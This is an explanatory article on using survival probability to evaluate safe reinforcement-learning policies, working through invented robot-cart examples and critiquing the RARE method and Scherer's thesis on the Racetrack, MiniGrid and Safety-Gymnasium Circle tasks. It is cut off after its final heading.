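# Survival probability as a metric for safe reinforcement-learning policies in tasks without a single goal

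## What a policy test measures

In reinforcement learning, survival probability is the probability that a trained program runs for a stated number of steps without a failure such as a crash. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, receiving a number that grades the outcome of its actions and shifting towards behaviour that earns high numbers. Researchers apply it to robots, driving and insulin dosing, where a failure can be expensive or fatal, so the trained program needs testing before anyone relies on it. For a task with a destination, the obvious test is to count how often the program gets there unharmed. That count is meaningless when the task has no destination, and it is of little use when a new destination appears each time the program reaches the last one.

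*Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Scherer, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Saarland University that has not been peer reviewed, extends RARE from grid worlds to simulated robots. RARE is a training method that concentrates practice on the situations where a program has the most room to improve. Its inventors scored their programs by the probability of reaching the goal. Neither of the two robot tasks had a single goal, so Scherer measured survival instead. Whether survival is a fair substitute depends on what each measure counts.

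### Ten episodes of a robot cart

A robot cart has to cross a storeroom to a charging dock without hitting the shelves. Its state is everything about the present that affects what happens next: its position, heading and speed, and the locations of the shelves. An action is one setting of the motor and steering. Each action leads to a new state, which depends partly on chance because the wheels slip. The cart also receives a reward after each action, which is 10 for reaching the dock, −5 for hitting a shelf and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action based on the current state. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning.

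An episode is one run, from a start state until the cart docks, crashes or uses up its steps. The horizon H is the number of steps over which the tester judges the policy, 20 for the cart. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Later rewards can be shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward at step k by γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward for docking is 4.8 at step 8 and 2.3 at step 15, so training on the discounted return favours the quick route.

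Safety benchmarks often total unsafe behaviour separately from reward and call this total the cost. Suppose tape on the storeroom floor marks a strip around every shelf. Each step on the strip adds 1 to the cost. A crash also adds 1 and ends the episode. The ten episodes below are fictional, and the calculations based on them don't come from any source.

| Episode | Ending | Last step | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
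| 1 | dock | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | dock | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | dock | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | dock | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | dock | 15 | 4 |
| 6 | crash | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | crash | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | crash | 16 | 3 |
| 9 | out of steps | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | out of steps | 20 | 0 |

T is the failure time, the step at which the cart crashes, and D is the step at which it docks. A cart that docks can no longer crash, so its T is infinite; likewise, D is infinite after a crash. If a cart runs out of steps, the tester knows only that T and D both exceed 20, which is enough here. The episode stops at step L, the smallest of T, D and H. R and C are the reward and cost at a step, and E is an average over episodes. For comparison, the last column shows a second policy that never switches the motor on.

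| Measure | Formula | Ten episodes | Parked cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-reaching probability | P(D ≤ H) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Survival probability | S(H) = P(T > H) | 0.7 | 1 |
| Mean return, undiscounted | E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_L] | 3.5 | 0 |
| Mean return, γ = 0.9 | E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(L−1)R_L] | 1.13 | 0 |
| Mean episode length | E[L] | 11.9 | 20 |
| Expected cost | E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_L] | 1.5 | 0 |
| Hazard rate | h(t) = P(T = t, given T ≥ t) | 0.2 at step 5, 0.125 at step 16, otherwise 0 | 0 |

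The parked cart is the better policy by survival and cost, and no policy could do better on either measure, but its probability of reaching the goal is the lowest possible. A policy that avoids failure by doing little or none of the task is a passive policy, and any measure that counts only failures will rank it at the top.

The moving cart has the higher return only because of the reward values chosen. If the crash penalty is raised from 5 to 20, the mean discounted return of the same ten episodes falls to −1.15, below the parked cart's 0. The order flips at a penalty of about 12.4, with no change in the driving. The choice of penalty matters more in training, where it affects how the policy learns to drive. In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) trained policies to drive a car across a grid and found that larger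 crash penalties taught them to stand still or move in circles, while smaller ones taught them to crash quickly.

Mean episode length is hard to interpret in this task because a short episode may be a quick success or an early crash. The five docking episodes last 10.6 steps on average, and the three crashes last 8.7. Mean length is useful in tasks where only a crash can end an episode early. It then equals S(0) + S(1) + … + S(H−1), the area under the survival curve, and it distinguishes two policies with the same S(H) when one tends to crash sooner.

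Expected cost also differs from survival because an episode can incur a high cost and still end safely. Of the 15 units of cost in the ten episodes, 10 come from episodes 3 and 5, in which the cart scraped along the tape and then docked safely. One long scrape adds as much cost as six crashes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) states that, in general, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. If both tape contact and crashes count as unsafe, half of the cart's episodes contain an unsafe step, and the mean is 1.5 unsafe steps per episode. A tester who counted any tape contact as a failure would therefore report a survival probability of 0.5 instead of 0.7 for the same driving.

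Survival probability and expected cost give the same information when the first unsafe step ends the episode, as in Scherer's robot tasks. Each episode then has at most one unsafe step, so the average number of unsafe steps per episode is 1 − S(H). Benchmarks and algorithms still mostly use expected cost. It has the same mathematical form as return, as Wachi and colleagues point out, so methods built for return also work for expected cost, whereas the probability of ever being unsafe is hard to optimise directly.

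The hazard rate breaks survival down by step. Two of ten carts crash at step 5, which gives 0.2. Eight carts have not crashed before step 16 and one of them does so then, which gives 1/8. Multiplying the chances of getting through each step recovers the survival probability:

S(H) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(H)) = 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7.

The eight carts in the 1/8 figure include five that were already in the dock. Only three were still moving at step 16, so a warehouse manager who wants to know how dangerous that step is for a cart on the floor needs the figure 1/3. Both figures are correct, but using 1/3 in the product gives 0.53, well below the share of carts that survived. The two figures are the same in tasks where only failure can end a run before the horizon.

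### Three kinds of task

The cart has one goal, and reaching it ends the episode. Racetrack, the grid-driving game, is built the same way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RARE, used Racetrack with the aim of maximising the probability of reaching the finish line.

Other tasks have no goal. In the Circle task that Scherer used, a simulated robot drives laps as fast and as close to the edge of a circle as it can, and on the harder levels it must also avoid walls. Still other tasks have many goals in succession. In Scherer's Goal task, a target appears at a random spot, and a new one appears each time the robot reaches the last, until the robot crashes or has taken 1,000 steps.

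Goal-reaching probability is well defined only in tasks where reaching a single goal ends the episode. Each episode then ends in one of three ways, and their probabilities add up to 1. For the cart, these are 0.5 for docking, 0.3 for crashing and 0.2 for running out of steps. In a task without a goal, the formula gives 0 for every policy. When goals come in succession, no episode ends in a goal either, because the run continues after each arrival. A tester could count the episodes with at least one goal reached, but then a robot that reaches one target and crashes would score the same as a robot that reaches thirty, and almost any competent policy would score close to 1 over a long episode. The mean number of goals reached would distinguish those two robots, but it is not a probability and doesn't show how the run ended. Survival probability requires only a definition of failure and a horizon,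 so it is defined in all three kinds of task.

Scherer justifies the switch to survival probability by calling survival "thematically similar" to reaching the goal. This is true for tasks with a single goal, and the relationship can be made exact. An episode that ends at the goal has no crash, so goal-reaching probability cannot exceed survival probability, and the difference between them is the share of episodes that run out of steps. If few episodes do, the two probabilities are almost equal. Without a single goal, this bound no longer applies, and a robot can have a survival probability of 1 without driving any laps or reaching any targets. The similarity is therefore weakest in the tasks for which Scherer needed it. The thesis also reports mean return and mean episode length, and mean return at least would reveal a robot that stood still.

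### Estimates with a stated error

Every probability so far is a property of a policy in its environment, and a tester sees only a finite number of runs. Ten episodes with seven survivors could easily come from a policy that survives half the time, or nine times in ten. Deep statistical model checking (DSMC), the method that Gros, Hermanns and colleagues proposed, deals with this by brute repetition. The tester freezes the trained network and lets it choose every action in a simulator. With the choices settled, only chance is left, and the runs become repeated trials to which ordinary statistics apply. Nobody has to look inside the network. The tester keeps simulating until the estimate meets a guarantee of the form

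P(error > ε) < κ,

where the error is the distance between the estimate and the true value, ε is the tolerance and κ the error rate. Their tests used ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05.

Suppose a test with those settings estimates the survival probability at 0.93. The tester may then take the true value to lie between 0.92 and 0.94, because the procedure's estimate is off by more than 0.01 in fewer than 5 per cent of uses. That 5 per cent limit refers to errors in the test, not to the risk of a crash, which is about 7 per cent here.

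The guarantee also covers only what the tester simulated. A different set of start positions, a longer horizon or a real floor with real shelves would each need its own test. The tolerance is in the same unit as the quantity the tester estimates. A tolerance of 0.01 is one percentage point for survival, but for return it could be large or negligible depending on the size of the rewards. The number of episodes required for a given ε and κ is a separate calculation. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) provides ready-made software for the procedure in Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement-learning environments.

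### Survival as not having arrived

Two methods from 2026 use the same vocabulary with the opposite sense. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues (2026), in *SVL*, present Survival Value Learning, a way to train policies that can reach many different goals on request. They borrow from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes until some event occurs. In medicine the event is often death. In Survival Value Learning it is arrival at the goal, so S(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that the agent has not got there yet. The agent receives −1 for every step short of the goal, and its expected discounted return works out as

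V = −(S(0) + γS(1) + γ²S(2) + …).

In the arrival sense, survival is the probability that the cart has not yet docked, so a good policy lowers it as fast as possible. Across the ten cart episodes, survival at step 20 is 0.5 in this sense, because five carts never docked, and 0.7 in the failure sense. A parked cart neither docks nor fails, so its survival is 1 under both definitions, which ranks it as the safest policy in the failure sense and the least useful in the arrival sense.

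The arrival version can't properly account for crashes. When an episode runs out of steps, the method records that arrival would have come after the cut-off, if at all. This is sound as long as the cut-off doesn't depend on how the agent was performing, but a crash does. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues say that catastrophic failures break this assumption and would need a model with competing events, which they leave to future work.

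*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) describes the follow-up method, which still defines survival in terms of arrival at a goal but changes what counts as arriving. Under the older definition, a simulated humanoid could lunge at the target, touch it, fall over and still succeed. The new version can require the agent to stay at the goal for several consecutive steps. The evaluation therefore reports two figures over 1,000 steps, the probability of touching the goal region at least once and the expected number of steps spent inside it, which can differ widely. Neither is a survival probability in the safety sense, because a humanoid that falls far from the target and one that wanders without reaching it both count as not having arrived.

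## Racetrack and MiniGrid, where there is one goal

In a task with one destination, a tester doesn't need separate measures for arrival and safety. A car that crashes or stands still never arrives, so both failures lower the probability of reaching the goal. Racetrack and MiniGrid are tasks of this kind, and the original experiments with RARE used both.

In Racetrack, which began as a pen-and-paper game, a car has to get from a start line to a goal line on a grid with walls. At each step the policy chooses one of nine actions, changing the car's horizontal and vertical velocity by −1, 0 or 1 each, and the car then moves by its new velocity. A car travelling at four cells per step travels six more cells even if it brakes at once, so the policy has to slow down well before a bend. The chosen acceleration fails at random, as if the road were wet, and the velocity then stays the same. In the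 RARE experiments, the acceleration failed 50 per cent of the time on the River map and 25 per cent of the time on two harder maps, Maze and Hansen-bigger. The simulator checks every cell between the old position and the new one, so a fast car can't jump over a wall. An episode ends when the car reaches the goal, when it crashes or after 100 steps.

MiniGrid is a family of small grid worlds. In the version that Gros and colleagues built for RARE, the agent starts in a corner and must open a door and reach a goal cell within 200 steps, without bumping into obstacles that move at random. Every combination of obstacle positions is a different state, so there are about 30 billion states, compared with at most 299,008 in the largest of the three Racetrack maps.

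In both tasks, a policy that reaches the goal in 80 of 100 episodes scores 0.80, whether the other 20 end in crashes or timeouts. This score is enough to rank policies if the tester considers a timeout as bad as a crash. A tester who considers a crash much worse also needs the crash rate.

### Reward is not the same as reaching the goal

The obvious reward for these tasks is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, each episode's return is then either 1 or 0, and the mean return equals the probability of reaching the goal. Training would therefore maximise the same quantity that the tester measures.

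This works poorly in practice. Meerkamp (2020) tried it on a small Racetrack map with 50 per cent noise in *Deep Statistical Model Refinement*, a master's thesis at Saarland University. The policy learned to drive reasonably well, but lost the ability within a few thousand episodes and never recovered it.

The trouble comes from deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the return that will follow each action in a given state. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Without a discount, a goal 50 steps away is worth as much as a goal 10 steps away, so nearly all actions that don't risk a crash have almost the same value, and small errors in the estimates determine where the car goes. When Meerkamp switched off the noise and let one such policy drive for 30 steps, the car moved back and forth, left and right, over five cells. When it started one cell from the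 goal, it drove away. Forbidding the car to return to an earlier state barely helped, because the state includes the velocity and the car could cross the same cells again at a different speed.

Discounting makes nearby goals worth more than distant ones, which gives the policy a direction to follow. But the mean return is then no longer the goal-reaching probability. With a reward of 1 at the goal it becomes

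mean return = P(D ≤ H) × (average of γ^(D−1) over the successful episodes),

where D is, as before, the step at which the episode reaches the goal. The second factor rewards speed, and a policy can make up for failures by being quick. Take two invented routes and a discount factor of 0.99. The careful route always takes 60 steps and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The fast route takes 30 steps and succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

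Careful: 0.95 × 0.99^59 = 0.525

Fast: 0.90 × 0.99^29 = 0.672

Training on this reward favours the fast route, which fails twice as often. It would still do so even if that route succeeded only 71 per cent of the time.

A penalty for crashing narrows the gap but is a clumsy way to close it. The RARE experiments on Racetrack gave a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −20 for hitting a wall. On that scale, the crash penalty would have to be about 295 before the careful route scored higher, even if every failed run crashed on its first step, where the penalty counts in full. Neither the example nor this calculation comes from a source. A penalty that large could also produce a passive policy.

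In *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart*, a bachelor's thesis from the same university, Müller (2022) compares two drives around one map. The first car drove fast and close to the walls, taking 29 steps and earning a return of 75.5. The second kept to the middle of the track, took 37 steps and earned 69.6. Müller would deploy the second car. Both drives succeeded, so the danger of the first car's driving would only show over many runs.

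### Testing from every cell

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method of that name with Racetrack as the test case and built it into the Modest Toolset, a collection of programs for analysing systems that involve chance. On Racetrack, the tester starts the car on one cell with velocity 0 and repeats the run until the estimated probability of reaching the goal meets the stated tolerance and error rate. The tester does the same for the other cells, then colours the map by success rate.

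The coloured map can show faults that the mean return hides. Meerkamp discusses a policy from the 2020 work after 70,000 and after 90,000 training episodes. The mean return was about the same at both points, but after 90,000 episodes there was an area of the map from which the car reached the goal at most a quarter of the time. An engineer who looked only at the return might well have kept the later network.

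The Modest Toolset can also compute the best success rate that any policy could achieve, at least on maps of this size, so the tester can see how much of the failure is due to the policy. On the small map, with 50 per cent noise, the optimal policy reaches the goal 95.41 per cent of the time, averaged over all start cells. The ordinary deep Q-learning policies that Meerkamp trained averaged 92.67 per cent. Most of their failures were therefore due to the slippery road, and more training could not have prevented them.

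With the tolerance and error rate both set to 0.05, Meerkamp needed 738 runs per cell. The Maze map had 606 start cells, so one complete test took 447,228 runs and about 230 seconds, while 1,000 episodes of training took about 40 seconds.

### Evaluation stages

If a test shows where the policy is weak, it can also decide where the policy should practise. Meerkamp automated this step. After every 1,000 training episodes, the program tested the policy from every start cell. If g(s) is the estimated success rate from cell s, the next episodes started there with probability

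(1 − g(s)) / (sum of 1 − g over all start cells).

Three cells with success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would get 10, 40 and 50 per cent of the starts. On the small map, this raised the average only from 92.67 to 92.83 per cent. The ordinary policies were already close to the optimum, leaving little room for improvement. Meerkamp also points out that most cells on that map are about equally hard, so shifting practice between them could help little. The thesis reports better policies on maps that mix easy and hard regions.

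A 2021 method called evaluation stages, which Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023) later extended, turned this into a general scheme. Training pauses at regular intervals while DSMC measures an evaluation function from a set of start states, then resumes with more focus on the states where the results were poor. The evaluation function can be any quantity that simulation can estimate. The method avoids the problem of the all-or-nothing reward because it leaves the original, easier-to-learn reward unchanged and uses the goal-reaching probability only to decide which states to focus on.

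The extra attention can take two forms. One is to start more episodes in the weak states. The other uses the replay buffer, a large store of past steps that deep Q-learning samples to update the network. The start states stay the same, but steps from episodes that began in a weak state are sampled more often. Meerkamp first tried ranking each step by the cell where it took place, but dropped the idea because it often favoured steps of little use for learning.

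On the Maze map, with episodes starting anywhere, Müller measured an average goal-reaching probability of 62 per cent for deep Q-learning and 72 per cent when evaluation stages chose the start states. But in most tasks, episodes don't start all over the map. When Müller allowed starts only on the start line of the River map, evaluation stages could choose only among those few cells. The policy reached the goal 80 per cent of the time and had little training on the right-hand side of the map, where it drove worst.

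### How RARE chooses where to practise

RARE removes the dependence on the start line by saving states the car has visited and starting later episodes from them. This idea comes from Go-Explore, an exploration method that returns to the states it has seen least. Müller's thesis combined it with evaluation stages. Gros, Müller and colleagues then added an estimate of regret, which is how far the policy falls short of what is possible from a given state.

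One round of the method has a learning stage (steps 1 to 5) and an evaluation stage (steps 6 to 9):

1. Pick a start state, either from the original start line or from the archive of saved states.
2. Restore it, which means setting the simulator to exactly that position and velocity. If the simulator has no such function, a separate policy trained to reach given states has to drive there.
3. Run an episode with the current policy and some random actions, and put its steps in the replay buffer.
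4. Add the informative states from this episode to the archive.
5. Update the network with samples from the replay buffer.
6. After a fixed number of episodes, cut the archive down to a fixed size, keeping states that differ from one another.
7. Use DSMC to measure the evaluation function from every archived state and every original start state.
8. Estimate the regret in each of them.
9. Convert the regrets into start probabilities or replay priorities for the next round.

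On Racetrack, training ran for 100,000 episodes, with an evaluation stage every 10,000. The archive for the Maze map held 151 states after each cut. DSMC used a tolerance of 0.05 during training, when precision matters least, and 0.01 for the final results. The looser tolerance during training greatly reduces the amount of simulation needed.

Step 4 uses two rules for what counts as informative. The first compares the network's value estimates before and after a move. If the estimate drops from 60 to 10 with no reward in between, either the estimates are poor or something went badly wrong in that move, and the state is worth another visit either way. The second rule measures novelty. A network with fixed random weights produces an output for each state, and another network learns to predict that output. Its predictions stay poor for states that the car has rarely visited.

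Gros and colleagues used either the mean return or the goal-reaching probability as the evaluation function. Survival probability can also serve as the evaluation function, which made Scherer's later version possible.

Practising wherever the success rate is lowest would be wasteful, because some places are hard for any policy. Imagine a narrow alley from which even a perfect driver reaches the goal only 60 per cent of the time. A policy that manages 55 per cent there has almost nothing left to learn. In a wide bend where 95 per cent is possible, 70 per cent leaves plenty of room. The regret is the difference between the best possible value and the current one. RARE doesn't know the best possible value, so it uses the best that earlier evaluation stages measured in nearby states:

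R(s) = E_best(s) − E(s).

Here E(s) is the current value of the evaluation function from state s. If no earlier measurement exists nearby, E_best is 1, the highest possible value, so that the agent practices plenty in new places.

If the policy has always done badly in some region, the best value on record there is also low, so the estimated regret is close to zero. RARE would then treat the region as hopeless when the policy may simply not have learned it yet. The paper doesn't test for this weakness. "Nearby" can also mislead, because it refers to the distance between the numbers that describe two states. Two cells on either side of a wall are close by that measure even when one is a long drive from the goal.

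The last step also has to stop the policy from forgetting the original task. Müller's early experiments showed that a policy which practised too much from saved states could forget how to drive from the start line. RARE therefore uses a balancing factor ψ, which is the average evaluation value from the original start states, kept between 0.2 and 0.8. Each state gets a weight:

w(s) = (1 − ψ) × (R(s) + c) for an original start state,

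w(s) = ψ × (R(s) + c) for an archived state.

The constant c, 0.2 in the experiments, gives every state some chance of selection. Dividing each weight by the sum of all weights gives the start probabilities. If the policy does badly from the start line, ψ is low and more episodes begin there. ψ has a lower limit of 0.2 because it would otherwise be 0 for a policy that has never reached the goal. No episode would then start from the archive, and the policy could not begin closer to the goal.

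The formulas here differ slightly from those in the published paper, which gives the limits on ψ in the wrong order, with 0.8 as the minimum and 0.2 as the maximum. The paper's start probabilities also don't add up to 1, because their denominator doesn't match the numerators. Gros and colleagues had printed the same formulas in a 2024 workshop version. The weights above keep the printed numerators and put the limits in the order that Müller's explanation implies.

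The following invented example has one start state and two archived states, with ψ = 0.4. It omits the step where RARE rescales the regrets to between 0 and 1. The last column shows the shares if the weights use the failure rate, 1 − E(s), instead of the regret.

| State | Success now | Best seen nearby | Regret | Share of starts | Share without regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start line | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 52% | 51% |
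| Narrow alley | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 17% | 28% |
| Wide bend | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 31% | 21% |

With regret, the bend gets almost twice as many starts as the alley. Without it, the alley gets more.

The RAREID variant uses these start probabilities. The other variant, RAREPR, chooses between the start line and the archive by a coin toss, then picks a state from the chosen group without using regret. It applies the weights in the replay buffer instead, where each stored step gets the weight of the state its episode started from.

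Both variants deliberately send the car to places where it tends to crash. The authors call this risk-confronting exploration, in contrast to methods that keep the agent away from danger while it learns. This is reasonable in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but bad for a robot that learns on a real floor. Neither variant changes the reward, so discounted return still differs from goal-reaching probability. Even if the extra practice made every value estimate perfect, the network would still choose the fast route in the earlier example.

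### What the experiments found

Gros and colleagues introduce the method with a Racetrack map on which deep Q-learning reached the goal with probability 0.50, Go-Explore with 0.65 and RARE with 0.74. The tolerance was 0.01, so imprecise testing can't explain the differences. But the tolerance doesn't account for variation between training runs, and a new seed could shift any of the three figures by more than 0.01.

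RARE's advantage on the three named maps depended on difficulty. On the River map, where driving straight ahead from the start line reaches a goal, RARE and the other methods performed about equally, apart from one outlier for Go-Explore. On Maze and Hansen-bigger, both RARE variants did better than the other methods, whether the evaluation function was return or goal-reaching probability.

The contrast was sharper in MiniGrid. Deep Q-learning never found the goal during training, and neither did a common extension of it that replays the steps with the largest prediction errors more often. Go-Explore found the goal, but both RARE variants scored clearly higher. A policy that never reaches the goal receives no positive reward and can learn only from the penalty for collisions. Starting from saved states helps because some of them lie beyond the door or close to the goal.

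The averages in these comparisons include only the training runs in which the policy learned to reach the goal at all, so they overstate the performance of methods that often fail completely. If three of a method's five runs produce policies that succeed 80 per cent of the time and the other two never reach the goal, the reported average is 0.80, but somebody who trains one policy with this method can expect a success rate of 0.48. RARE's real advantage over the simpler methods is larger than the averages show if those methods failed completely more often than RARE did, and smaller if RARE failed completely more often.

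One experiment tested whether regret matters by removing it from the weights, as in the last column of the table. It used a version of the Maze map with an extra area at the bottom, connected to the rest only through narrow passages where even good driving often fails. Go-Explore didn't find a way out of that area. The replay variant without regret did, but it kept training there long after there was little left to gain, and adding regret reduced the time it spent there. RAREID also had a higher return and goal-reaching probability with regret than without it. The map was designed to bring out this effect, so the experiment shows that regret can help, but not how much it helps on ordinary maps.

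Starting from saved states probably accounts for the largest gains. Müller's version had no regret estimate, yet on Hansen-bigger it produced policies with a high goal-reaching probability, while deep Q-learning and its extension didn't learn to reach the goal from the start line in 100,000 episodes. On Maze, the improvement was at most 3 percentage points when the evaluations set the start states and up to 15 when they set the replay priorities. Müller reports the best policies for each way of choosing saved states. These methods had four settings to pick from, while the ordinary algorithms had one, so the smaller differences may be partly due to selection.

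All of these successes used deep Q-learning. Gros and colleagues write that RAREID can be combined with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. Müller had combined the forerunner with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small steps and keeps no replay buffer. Even with 400,000 episodes, the policies reached the goal from the start line only on the River map, and too rarely to be useful. Plain PPO did no better, and Müller attributes the failure to PPO learning slowly on Racetrack.

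## The Circle task, where there is no goal

In the Circle task, a robot drives laps and has no goal to reach, so a tester can't count arrivals as on Racetrack. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes Circle in a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, a collection of simulated robots and tasks with separate rewards and costs. Scherer used the benchmark because its robots move and steer continuously instead of moving on a grid.

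### A reward that pulls towards the walls

The robot drives anticlockwise inside a circle of radius 1.5 and earns more the faster it goes and the closer it stays to the edge. Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle*, the documentation page for the task, gives the reward at each step as

R = 1 / (1 + |r − r_circle|) × (−u·y + v·x) / r.

Here x and y are the robot's coordinates measured from the centre, r is its distance from the centre, r_circle is the circle's radius of 1.5, and u and v are the robot's velocities in the x and y directions. The first factor is 1 on the circle's edge and shrinks as the robot moves away from the edge in either direction. The second factor is the robot's anticlockwise speed, which is 0 when the robot stands still or drives straight outwards and negative when it circles clockwise.

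Scherer uses the same formula, multiplied by 0.1. The paper by Ji and colleagues prints it without the division by r. The best distance from the centre is 1.5 in both versions, but the printed version gives less reward for laps closer to the centre.

Level 0 has no walls and no cost. Level 1 has two walls, 1.125 to the left and right of the centre, and level 2 adds two more above and below. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation describes the walls as non-solid, so a robot can drive through them, and each step on the far side incurs a cost of 1.

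The edge of the circle, where the reward is highest, therefore lies partly beyond the walls, with 46 per cent of it outside at level 1 and 92 per cent at level 2. These figures are calculated from the geometry, not taken from a source. Ji and colleagues trained PPO, which ignores cost, at level 1 and measured an average cost per episode of about 203 for one robot and 209 for another, against the limit of 25 they set for their comparison. If those episodes lasted the 500 steps given in the documentation, the robots spent about 40 per cent of their time beyond the walls, which is roughly what one would expect if they just followed the edge.

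A robot that stays inside the walls can still get most of the reward. Where the circle extends furthest past the wall, a robot right next to the wall gets 73 per cent of the reward it would get on the circle's edge at the same speed. If it keeps a further 0.125 away from the wall, it gets 67 per cent. This safety margin slightly reduces the reward at every step, so training may not produce a policy that keeps it.

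### Cost as the end of an episode

In the original task, an episode ends only after 500 steps. Reaching a particular position on the circle does not complete the task, because the robot passes it again on the next lap and can always earn more reward by continuing.

Scherer changed the rules so that the first step with any cost ends the episode and counts as a crash. Every episode then ends either in a crash or at the step limit, and survival probability is the probability of reaching the step limit.

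This suits PPO, SAC (the other algorithm in the experiments) and RARE, because none of them can use a separate cost signal. The tester also no longer has to decide how much cost is acceptable. Scherer also argues that a violation in such a task could represent a catastrophic failure in the real world, which a robot must always avoid.

The robot still has a reason to avoid the walls after the change, so the thesis goes too far when it says that the change removes any notion of safety from the feedback during training. The reward formula doesn't mention the walls, but a robot that crashes at step 100 loses the reward for the other 400 steps. On level 0, the plain PPO policies for one robot earned 20.71 per episode, or about 0.04 per step, so such a crash would lose about 16 points before discounting.

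The conversion also loses information. For example, suppose two policies are each tested for 100 episodes under the original rules. The first clips the wall for a single step in every episode and steers back. The second never touches the wall in 95 episodes, but in the other five it drives through and stays outside for 400 steps.

| Policy | Mean cost per episode | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|
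| Clips the wall once in every episode | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves for 400 steps in 5 of 100 episodes | 20 | 0.95 |

Both would meet the benchmark's limit of 25, and the two measures rank them in opposite order. Survival gives the right order if the wall stands for a cliff, because the first robot falls off every time, but the first robot is better if the wall stands for a painted line. A third policy that clipped the wall ten times per episode would also have a survival probability of 0, so survival can't distinguish repeated violations from a single one.

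Survival probability also doesn't reflect how severe a violation is. According to Safety-Gymnasium, the cost in Circle is 1 per step however far out of bounds the robot is, but in the hazard areas of the benchmark's other tasks, it rises towards the centre. If any cost ends the episode, grazing a hazard area counts the same as driving through the middle of it.

Recovery is a problem for training as well as testing, because every episode stops at the wall and the policy can't learn how to return from the far side. This would matter for a robot that sometimes drifts over a line and has to get back, but not where crossing the boundary means falling off a cliff.

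### How Scherer set up the comparison

Deep Q-learning picks the best action from a finite list, such as the nine on Racetrack, but a motor setting can be any number between −1 and 1. Scherer therefore used PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which both handle continuous actions. Unlike PPO, SAC keeps a replay buffer. It also adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward. RAREID, which chooses the states where episodes start, works with both algorithms. RAREPR works only with SAC because it needs a replay buffer.

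The experiments used two robots, Point and Car. Point has one motor for driving forwards and backwards and another for turning. Car has two separately driven wheels, and it is harder to control because steering and accelerating both require coordinating the two wheels.

The benchmark normally places the robot at random in a square around the centre. Scherer started every ordinary episode at the exact centre, assuming RARE would help more when the usual start positions cover little of the map. This is a fair way to look for an effect, but the results come from a setting chosen to suit RARE. The benchmark also had no function for restoring a saved state, so Scherer added one.

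Scherer trained each method with five seeds for every robot and level. Each run lasted one million steps and saved a checkpoint of the policy every 50,000 steps. Scherer kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward from each run and tested it with DSMC, using at least 100 episodes and tolerances of 1 for return, 25 steps for episode length and 0.1 for survival probability. The thesis reports the mean and standard deviation of the five estimates. In RARE, return determined where the policy practised, so survival played no part in the training.

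In a second series, a crash reduced the reward by 2.5, about as much as Car earned in 60 steps on level 0. This series covered only the levels with walls, and its runs lasted five million steps.

### Where RARE helped and where it didn't

Level 0 has nothing to crash into, so every policy had a survival probability of 1. The returns were also nearly the same. With Car, PPO averaged 20.71 and RAREID with PPO averaged 20.45, a difference well within the tolerance.

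The next table shows whether each algorithm's average survival probability was higher or lower with RARE than without it on the levels with walls. The entries follow Scherer's descriptions, and some of the differences are small.

| Robot and level | Crash penalty | RAREID with PPO | RAREID with SAC | RAREPR with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, level 1 | none | lower | higher | higher |
| Car, level 2 | none | higher | higher | higher |
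| Point, level 1 | none | higher | higher | higher |
| Point, level 2 | none | lower | lower | lower |
| Car, level 1 | 2.5 | lower | lower | higher |
| Car, level 2 | 2.5 | higher | higher | lower |
| Point, level 1 | 2.5 | lower | lower | lower |
| Point, level 2 | 2.5 | similar | lower | similar |

Without the penalty, RARE did better in eight of twelve comparisons. The clearest gains were with SAC and Car at level 1, where both variants survived notably more often than plain SAC. They also did better at level 2, but survival varied so much between seeds for all three SAC methods that five new seeds could easily change the order of the averages.

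With the penalty, RARE was ahead in three comparisons and behind in seven. Scherer concludes that, apart from one outlier, RARE did better on average than the plain algorithms on Circle. The table supports this only for the series without the penalty.

According to the thesis, the penalty improved the plain algorithms so much that RARE had less to add. That explanation is plausible, and Meerkamp saw something similar on an easy Racetrack map. But the policies in the second series also trained for five times as long, which alone could have improved the plain algorithms. A Circle run of five million steps without the penalty would have shown which change was responsible, but the thesis doesn't include one.

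RARE's worst result was with Point at level 2 and no penalty. Plain SAC reached a mean survival probability of 1.00 (standard deviation 0.01), with a higher return and longer episodes than both RARE variants, whose survival was considerably lower and varied more between seeds. RAREID with PPO also did worse than plain PPO there. Scherer suspects that one bad seed pulled down the average. This is possible with only five seeds, but it would have had to happen in all three RARE groups.

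A ceiling effect may explain part of the result with SAC. If plain SAC already survives every time, RARE can at best equal it, and RARE gets less practice from the original start because it moves some of that practice to saved states. The training curves don't resolve this, because the thesis says in one place that plain SAC crashed less often than the RARE variants during training on this level, and in another that RAREID crashed less often than plain SAC.

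### Variation between seeds

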